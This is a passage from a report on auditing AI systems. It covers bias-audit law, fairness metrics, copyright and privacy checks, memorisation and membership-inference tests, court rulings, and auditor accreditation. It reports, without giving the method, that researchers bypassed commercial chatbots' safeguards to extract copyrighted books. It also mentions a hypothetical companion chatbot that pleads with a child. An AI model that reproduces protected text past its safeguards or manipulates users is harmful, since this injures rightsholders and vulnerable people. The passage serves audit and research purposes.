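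The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits. Declining was a poor choice, because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them. Enforcement may still become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

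### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with complete data and honest auditors, New York would have faced a harder problem, because a tool can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The tool advances 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

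| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 10 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of advancing in either. But the impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. An employer may also object that, among the candidates the tool advances, those from group B are less likely to be qualified.

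Better engineering can't remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, and the tool advances a share *t* of the qualified and *f* of the unqualified, the selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference in selection rates is (*p*A − *p*B)(*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. If the groups differ in *p*, the gap disappears only when *t* equals *f*, and the tool then identifies qualified people no better than chance. The employer could instead advance 12 more people from group B, but then the error rates would differ.

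Comparing error rates also requires someone to decide who is qualified. If the figures of 50 and 30 come from the ratings of prejudiced managers, equal error rates would preserve the prejudice. A paired-prompt test avoids that decision by comparing applications that are identical except for the name, but it measures only whether the name affects the result. A tool that ignored names would pass and could still have an impact ratio of 0.76.

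An auditor free to choose among these measures could often determine the verdict, and the company under audit usually pays the auditor. How much equal outcomes for groups should count against equal treatment of individuals is also a political judgement, which skill in testing cannot settle. Legislators should therefore specify the measure, the groups and the threshold for each use, as well as how certain the auditor must be. Local Law 144 specifies the measure and the groups, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that its rules leave the auditor to decide how to interpret the evidence. Auditors can still report other measures, and should do so when those give a different result from the required one.

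Governments also disagree on the choice. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes regardless of intent), which contain the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have written liability for disparate impact into state law, and that some of them have formally adopted the federal guidelines. An impact ratio of 0.75 could therefore support a claim under state law even if the EEOC declined to pursue it.

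## Checking privacy and copyright compliance

Compliance with privacy and copyright law depends on what the developer put into the training data and what the system outputs. Privacy and copyright overlap a good deal here. A patient's account of an illness on a web forum, for example, is personal data and usually a copyrighted text as well. An auditor checking either would ask how the developer got the account, what right the developer had to keep it, and whether the system can now repeat it. Documents are the best evidence of how a developer obtained and kept its material, and technical tests are the best evidence of what the system repeats.

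### Start with the documents

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case authors brought over the training of Claude. He held that training on books was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the decision relied entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. No conversation with Claude could have revealed which books Anthropic had bought and which it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

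An auditor needs an inventory of the training data more than any other document. For each source, it should record when and how the company obtained the material, the licence or other legal basis for using it, any opt-out in force on that date, how long the company keeps the raw copy, and how it deletes it. The auditor should pick entries from the inventory and find them in the stored data to confirm that the inventory is accurate. Also looking in the inventory for items picked from the stored data can expose a source that the company left out, which is the more serious problem.

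Website owners often opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Owners can change the file at any time, so the auditor needs the version from the day of the crawl. Suppose the auditor draws 300 pages at random from the crawl records and finds that none broke the site's instructions. By the rule of three, breaches probably affect less than 1% of the pages, but in a crawl of ten billion pages that could still be nearly 100 million. The check also misses work copied from sites that opted out. If a newspaper blocks the crawler but another site reposts its articles without permission, the crawler can collect them there without breaking either site's instructions.

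Auditors need to read the terms of each licence as well as confirm that one exists. A 2019 contract that lets a company display photographs may not let it train a model on them, and a licence to train one model may not cover a later one.

Tobin's operator has none of these training records because it licensed the model from another firm. Its auditor must get them from that firm or state in the report that nobody checked them. The operator does hold its users' conversations and Tobin's stored memories of them, so the auditor would read the retention schedule, the privacy notice, and the contract that determines whether the model's developer may train on the chats.

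### Europe's two copyright duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act places two copyright duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining (automated analysis). A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for such mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office.

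Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the summary, a provider names the large public datasets it used and says whether it used licensed material, synthetic data or its own users' data. For material it scraped from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist can't use the summary to find out whether a particular book was in the training data, because the template doesn't ask for individual works. But an auditor with access to the crawl records can recalculate the domain list and compare it with the published one, which is a check with a clearer right answer than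 most in this field.

Signatories to the copyright chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice promise to write and follow a copyright policy, and to crawl only material they can lawfully access, without bypassing paywalls or visiting sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent, large-scale infringers. They also promise to obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs, take proportionate measures against infringing outputs, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code. The Article 53 duties still bind both companies, which must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

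An auditor could test most of these promises, for example by sending ten complaints to the contact address and checking how they are handled. The promise about outputs is the hardest to audit because the code doesn't set a maximum rate of reproduction.

### China's audits of personal information

China requires privacy audits by law. Its measures on personal-information compliance audits, in force since May 2025, apply to all types of businesses, including AI companies. A business that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must complete an audit at least every two years. It may carry out the audit itself or hire a professional firm.

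A regulator can order a business of any size to hire an outside auditor when its processing poses serious risks or may infringe the rights of many people, or after a large security incident. An incident counts as large if it exposes, alters or destroys the information of at least a million people, or sensitive information about at least 100,000. The business must fix the problems the auditor finds and report back to the regulator. No firm may audit the same business more than three times in a row.

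If Tobin had 12 million users in China, its operator would have to complete these audits as well as the pre-launch security assessment. The official checklist covers how the organisation handles information, including consent, notices, sharing with other companies, automated decisions, children's data and deletion. An operator could therefore pass even if its model outputs a stranger's home address, a problem that can only be found by testing the model.

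### Testing for memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its weights contain enough information to reproduce it closely. Researchers usually detect memorisation through extraction, which means getting the model to produce the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) stresses that memorisation and extraction are different, because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

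A match may also be a coincidence, since a model could produce a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table" without copying it. According to Cooper, researchers in the field normally require a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), or about 37 words. The tester must also make sure that the request didn't supply the matching text, because repeating a sentence on request shows only that a chatbot can follow instructions.

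Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches are mistaken for memorisation. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries written after the training ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had seen. The corresponding false-positive rate, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be new to the model.

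Cooper and colleagues propose a test that makes this comparison routine. An auditor calculates the probability that the model will generate a suspect passage, then does the same for *N* similar passages that the model can't have seen. The *p*-value is (1 + the number of unseen passages with a probability at least as high) / (*N* + 1). If there are 999 unseen passages and all have a lower probability than the suspect passage, the *p*-value is 1/1,000. To do this well, the auditor needs the model's internal scores and comparison passages that resemble the suspect one. For example, a passage from an old thriller can be fairly compared with one from a new thriller, but not with one from a tax manual.

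The 37-word minimum suits prose but not personal data. A phone number is much shorter, yet a model that gives the correct number for a named private person on the first attempt is very unlikely to have guessed it. A correct nationality is weaker evidence, because the model may have inferred it from the surname. The auditor therefore has to judge how easily a model could have produced each answer without having been trained on it.

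### Books in open and commercial models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest to test. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 of them on 200 books and found that memorisation varied widely by model and book. Cooper and colleagues later examined four books with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each with a newer book by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, about half of *The Hunger Games*, just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

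Users could never obtain most of that text in practice. If a model generates a passage with probability *p*, a user needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of obtaining it. Some of the memorised passages had a probability of around 10^−21. At a thousand attempts a second, a user would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for the same chance of obtaining one. Cooper and colleagues calculated that with 100,000 attempts per passage, they could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if they allowed small differences.

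Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage copying, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In single runs, they extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced all four. Across the 11 copyrighted books tested, most attempts yielded 10% of the text or less.

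Testing only *Harry Potter* would greatly overestimate how much a model reproduces of an ordinary novel, while testing only obscure novels would miss the worst cases. The sample should include famous books, ordinary ones and any that rightsholders have complained about, with separate results for each group. The auditor should also report ordinary requests separately from attempts to defeat the safeguards, because a model that returns three pages of the original when asked for a summary poses a different problem from one that does so only after repeated attempts to extract the text.

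Some published figures deserve less trust than others. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that further training made commercial models reproduce substantial parts of copyrighted books, but Cooper objects that its headline measure counts matches of only five words and has no control using books the models had not seen. Cooper made the criticism public after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court. Cooper also co-wrote the work on Llama and the study of commercial models, so much of the best evidence comes from one circle of researchers, and other groups should repeat their work.

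### Why membership inference is weak proof

Testers often want to know whether a particular item was in the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to work this out from the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on commercial classifiers, including some trained on hospital records, where a person's presence in the data reveals that they were a patient. With a language model, the tester usually looks for text that the model predicts unexpectedly well, but some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it.

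*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) imagines an auditor who presents a jury with evidence from such an attack that an item was in a model's training data. The company could discredit this evidence by showing that the method also flags very similar items that were never in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem. To know how often the method makes false accusations, the accuser must know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed item, and retraining a large model to find out is expensive.

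In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, with extra documents added. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add. The model's original developer had already published the result of the same training without the additions, so the researchers could compare two nearly identical models.

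Even with this ideal comparison, the main method detected only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If an auditor uses it on 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, it will correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine, so roughly 70% of the flags will be false. A refined score with separate thresholds for each kind of document detected 31.4%. Methods without a comparison model did little better than chance.

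Training data is easier to detect when the model has seen each document several times and when there are more documents to test. The main method caught most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times, which may partly explain why famous books are so much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, and 87 pairs when they had only an earlier published version of the model for comparison. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a much better chance of proving its case than a poet with one poem, provided it can find similar articles that the developer certainly did not use.

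A developer can also weaken the signal that membership tests detect. Ertan and colleagues trained models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts, and existing tests performed much worse. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for copyright auditing. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that the developer left a work out of the training data.

Owners who plan ahead can get stronger proof. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are unique pieces of text planted in published material. For example, a publisher could write 1,000 versions of a sentence, each with a different random number, and publish one chosen at random. A model that was not trained on the published version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability of the thousand. Watermarking text or extracting long passages from a model can also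 provide sound proof.

For an auditor with access to the training data, searching it is quicker and far more reliable than membership inference, which estimates from a model's behavior whether particular data was used to train it. Membership inference is still useful as a cross-check, because if it suggests that the model was trained on a collection missing from the inventory, the auditor has a good reason to ask for more files.

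### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. A developer would therefore benefit greatly if its trained model counted as anonymous, even though the training data was full of names. The EDPB (2024), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, rejected a general rule that such models are anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, so authorities must decide case by case.

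Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* quotes the two conditions for treating a model as anonymous. It must be unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, or extract their data through queries. The board considers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that is anonymous on a server with restricted access may no longer be anonymous once anyone can download it.

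Under the opinion, authorities may look at how the developer chose and cleaned its data, at internal or external audits of its documents, and at tests of whether the model resists membership inference, extraction and other attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the tester tried. A membership inference method that detects 3.8% of documents provides weak evidence against a developer, but if those documents are medical records, the developer can't dismiss a leak of that size as harmless.

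If the model isn't anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for the personal data in it. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) outlined three steps: the developer must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh it. An auditor can check whether the developer worked through all three steps before training and got its facts right. A regulator or court decides whether a better companion chatbot justifies using strangers' forum posts.

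CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists unlawfully trained models among the opinion's main topics. If the same company trains and runs the model, and personal data remains in it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too. If another company runs the model, that company must make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. Tobin's operator is in this position, so it should at least ask whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, but it still applies to what users type into it. In a serious case, an authority can order a company to erase the training data or even the model.

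### Correction, deletion and leaks

Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in many circumstances, have their data erased. The company normally has a month to respond. Unlike a customer database, a model has no separate record for each person that an employee could correct or delete, so a developer usually has to block certain answers, retrain the model without the data, or try to alter the weights.

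If a chatbot wrongly tells people that a man has a criminal record, a filter on his name may block the claim. But the false association could remain in the model's weights and reappear when someone describes him without naming him. An auditor can test for that by describing him in different ways and languages. Whether a filter satisfies the right to erasure is a legal question, which the auditor should not try to answer in a test report.

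Personal information in logs and memory is easier to find. The auditor can open an account with Tobin, mention an invented aunt with an unusual name, and then ask the operator to delete the conversation. If Tobin later mentions the aunt, the deletion failed. If Tobin mentions her to a different user, the system is leaking information between accounts. One such reply is proof, because nobody else could have told Tobin about her.

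A clean result covers only the parts of the system that the auditor examined. Copies of a chat may also be in backups, error reports, staff review files and the records of the firm that supplies the model, so the auditor should follow a sample of deletion requests through all of them. Ordinary software bugs can also leak data. In March 2023, one such bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority cited the incident when it acted against the service that month.

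A deletion policy that was accurate when written can be wrong a year later. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI, in copyright litigation against it, to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted for months. The auditor should therefore ask about court orders as well as settings. It would be reasonable to check deletion more often than every two years for a companion chatbot, because people confide things in it that they may not tell their families.

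### What courts have decided about memorised works

Courts in copyright cases may have to judge the copying of works into a training set, the presence of a work in the model's weights, and its reproduction in an answer. The rulings so far deal with different steps, and it's easy to read too much into any one ruling.

The clearest ruling on memorisation comes from Germany, where GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine songs. GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple queries (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld GEMA's claims. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this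 was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining does not cover memorising and reproducing lyrics, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains. So a developer that respects every opt-out may still infringe copyright if its model memorises a song. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still required the provider to prevent further infringement. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

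A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The photo agency Getty had dropped its claims over training and outputs during the case. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the image model Stable Diffusion. The judge rejected it because the evidence showed that the model's weights never contained or stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), and copying pictures to train a model does not by itself make the model an infringing copy.

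Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 because the legal point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells also lists the appeal as pending. Getty might gain little even if it wins because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, only users of the downloadable version bring the weights into Britain, while the web version runs on servers abroad.

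Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat the two judgments as opposite answers on whether a model contains a copy. The courts also had different evidence, since Munich had lyrics the chatbot had produced, while London had evidence that the weights held no pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. On that approach, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could realistically extract would matter much more than the 68.5% that Llama had memorised. Lemley, a law professor, discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the US cases.

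More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI were pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote, and no US court had decided whether a model is itself a copy of works it has memorised. In 2025 the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* both held that training was fair use, but the *Kadrey* judge stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Ahmed and colleagues add that the authors in both cases did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. Neither judge therefore decided how the law would treat a chatbot that recites most of a novel.

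The first US appeal ruling on AI training went against the AI company, but the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross Intelligence had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search engine, which returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that the summaries were protected by copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. The opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and emphasises that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

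Both sides still disagree about how far that reasoning extends. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads it as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

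The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases brought by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports OpenAI and argues that the court should judge outputs under realistic conditions. On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. An auditor can inform both arguments by measuring how often ordinary requests produce copied text and finding out where the company got its books.

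### What an auditor can sign

An auditor should sign only narrow statements about privacy and copyright, each tied to a version of the system, a sample and a date. No set of tests could support a general statement that a system "complies with copyright law" or "respects privacy", and a judge might disagree with it a month later.

| Subject | What an auditor can certify | What a regulator or court must decide |
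|---|---|---|
| Training sources | Every item in a random sample of the data matched an entry in the inventory | Whether the copying was lawful or fair use |
| Opt-outs | A policy exists, and none of 300 sampled pages broke an opt-out | Whether an unusual or late opt-out was legally valid |
| Memorised works | Ordinary requests produced matches of 37 words or more below a stated rate, for a listed set of works | Whether a match infringes copyright, and whether the model is a copy |
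| Personal data in the model | The company documented its legitimate interest, and named attacks failed | Whether that interest is lawful, and whether the model is anonymous |
| Deletion | The operator removed all sampled chats from the systems checked within a month | Whether filtering a model's answers satisfies the right to erasure |

For Tobin, the auditor might report that 3,000 ordinary requests about 100 named books produced no passage of 37 words or more, which puts the rate for such requests below about 0.1%. If the appeal court in Munich changes the law on memorised lyrics, that figure will still be correct for the version the auditor tested. The operator's lawyers would then have to decide whether 0.1% is low enough.

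## How auditors are qualified and accredited

An auditor's finding that 3,000 requests produced no copied passage is reliable only if the auditor chose sensible requests and counted the matches correctly. Most readers of the report can't check either, so they have to trust the auditor's skill or rely on somebody who has tested it. International standards, EU law and two California laws offer ways to vouch for auditors, but none yet requires auditors to prove that they can find a fault in a chatbot.

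### The chain behind a certificate

If Tobin's operator wants a certificate for how it manages AI, it hires a certifier to audit the company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, has already assessed the certifier. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another so that countries can accept each other's certificates.

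The accreditation body follows ISO/IEC 17011. It checks the certifier's procedures and staff records, and watches the certifier's auditors at work in a client's offices. It must repeat the full assessment at least every five years, with visits in between, and it may not sell certification or consultancy.

The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules for certifying management systems of any kind. It first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns every year, and the certificate expires after three years unless the company passes again.

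ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules for certifiers that work on AI, mainly about auditor competence and audit time. The certifier must define what its auditors need to know about AI technology, its risks and the relevant law, and assemble a team with that knowledge. It must also work out how long the audit should take from factors such as the number of people doing AI work and the complexity of the systems, which makes it harder to win business by offering an unrealistically short audit.

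A company can also buy a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has assessed. This certificate may look much like one from an accredited certifier, so a careful customer would check for the certifier in an accreditation body's public register.

Even an accredited certificate covers only the management system. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. At Tobin's operator, the certifier would check that somebody is responsible for AI risks, that the company assesses Tobin's effects on users and that it records incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often a chatbot may plead with a child, so the operator might well keep its certificate if it had assessed the pleading, judged it acceptable and documented its reasons.

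Accreditation can also cover product tests. A laboratory can be accredited to measure lead in the paint on toys because chemists agree on the method and the law sets a limit. Nobody has agreed on a comparable method and limit for flattery by generative AI.

### The accountants' alternative

Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, argues that AI auditors should follow the rules of professional assurance instead of inventing their own. The main international standard is ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It requires an independent and competent practitioner, sufficient evidence, and criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that selection rates for men and women stay within a stated tolerance can meet these requirements, but "the system is fair" is too vague to do so.

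ISAE 3000 requires auditors to state whether they are giving reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance means the auditor gives an opinion that the claim holds, while limited assurance means the auditor reports only whether they found anything to suggest it is wrong.

The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as its benchmark for audits under the Digital Services Act. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk process and followed it. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. Brown's company, BABL AI, lobbied for the Commission's choice and sells audits and auditor training, so Brown has an interest in calling the framework a success. That makes the admission that technical criteria were scarce more convincing.

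### Notified bodies in the European Union

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. An organisation that wants to become one under the AI Act applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Accreditation helps but isn't compulsory. Under Article 29 of the 2024 text (SpringLex, 2024), an applicant without an accreditation certificate can submit other documentary evidence of its competence. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under the 2024 text, they have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't.

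Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. It must have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge work it has contracted out, and it must carry liability insurance. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts. Notified bodies can withdraw certificates they have issued.

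The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2, 2025, but the duties that would create most of their work start later. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

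Most high-risk systems under the AI Act will never be assessed by a notified body. For nearly all the systems listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents and signs a declaration that the system complies. The Act doesn't require an outside examiner for a tool that scores job applicants, for example. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body.

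Biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, most need a notified body. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the rest are still unpublished in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no specifications, these providers will have to compete for notified bodies. Member states had designated only a few by early 2026, according to Standard Intelligence's *notified bodies*.

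Tobin isn't on the high-risk list. If its operator added a feature that inferred users' feelings from their voices, it would count as emotion recognition and fall in the biometric category. Inferring feelings from typed messages would not, because text isn't biometric data.

General-purpose models, including the one Tobin is built on, need no certificate. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. It points developers to the voluntary Code of Practice, but the European Parliament notes that the code does not carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

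### California's registry

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit", which the text on CalMatters defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit under Adam's Law fits this definition. Academics who test Tobin for a research paper probably don't need to register, because they aren't examining the operator's compliance.

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029. To register, an auditor gives the agency:

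- its business name and contact details
- the Californian laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. To register, it has to fill in the form and pay the fee, but it doesn't have to pass an exam, show a sample audit or have any minimum experience. A firm with no certifications can register without listing any, and the act doesn't require the agency to check the answers on the form.

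The act requires a registered auditor to assign a team that collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, and to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. But nobody has to verify this before the audit begins. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, and it should use that power before 2029.

Customers could easily mistake an auditor's registration number for a state endorsement. Auditors must display the number on all advertising for covered audits, but the warning that registration is not an endorsement need only appear on the agency's website.

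From 2029, removal from the registry will end an auditor's right to sell covered audits. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. Before it removes an auditor, it must give written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision. But few people will have both the information and a reason to complain. Under Adam's Law, the public never sees the full report, and an operator has no reason to object to an auditor who was too lenient. New York City's regulator also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and it caught few violations. In California, the auditor's own employees will be best placed to see misconduct, and the act protects them from retaliation.

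The act sets no penalty of its own for an unregistered firm that sells covered audits. Enforcement would probably rest on California's general law against unlawful business practices.

Licensed accountants must also register, but the act treats them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This arrangement is sensible for independence and record-keeping, where accountants have long experience and a regulator that can take away their licence. It is much less sensible for technical skill, since a person can qualify as an accountant without ever testing a language model.

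### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 comes closer to a test of skill. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims.

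At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable ways to measure them, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The agency could do this by reading paperwork or by setting a practical exam.

It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. An IVO that loses its designation stays on the AB 1405 registry, and could go on selling ordinary compliance audits, unless the agency removes it from there as well.

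No company has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. The main incentive is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the act, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Tobin's operator could reasonably pay extra for that legal benefit. It could also satisfy Adam's Law with a cheaper firm that has registered but never applied for designation.

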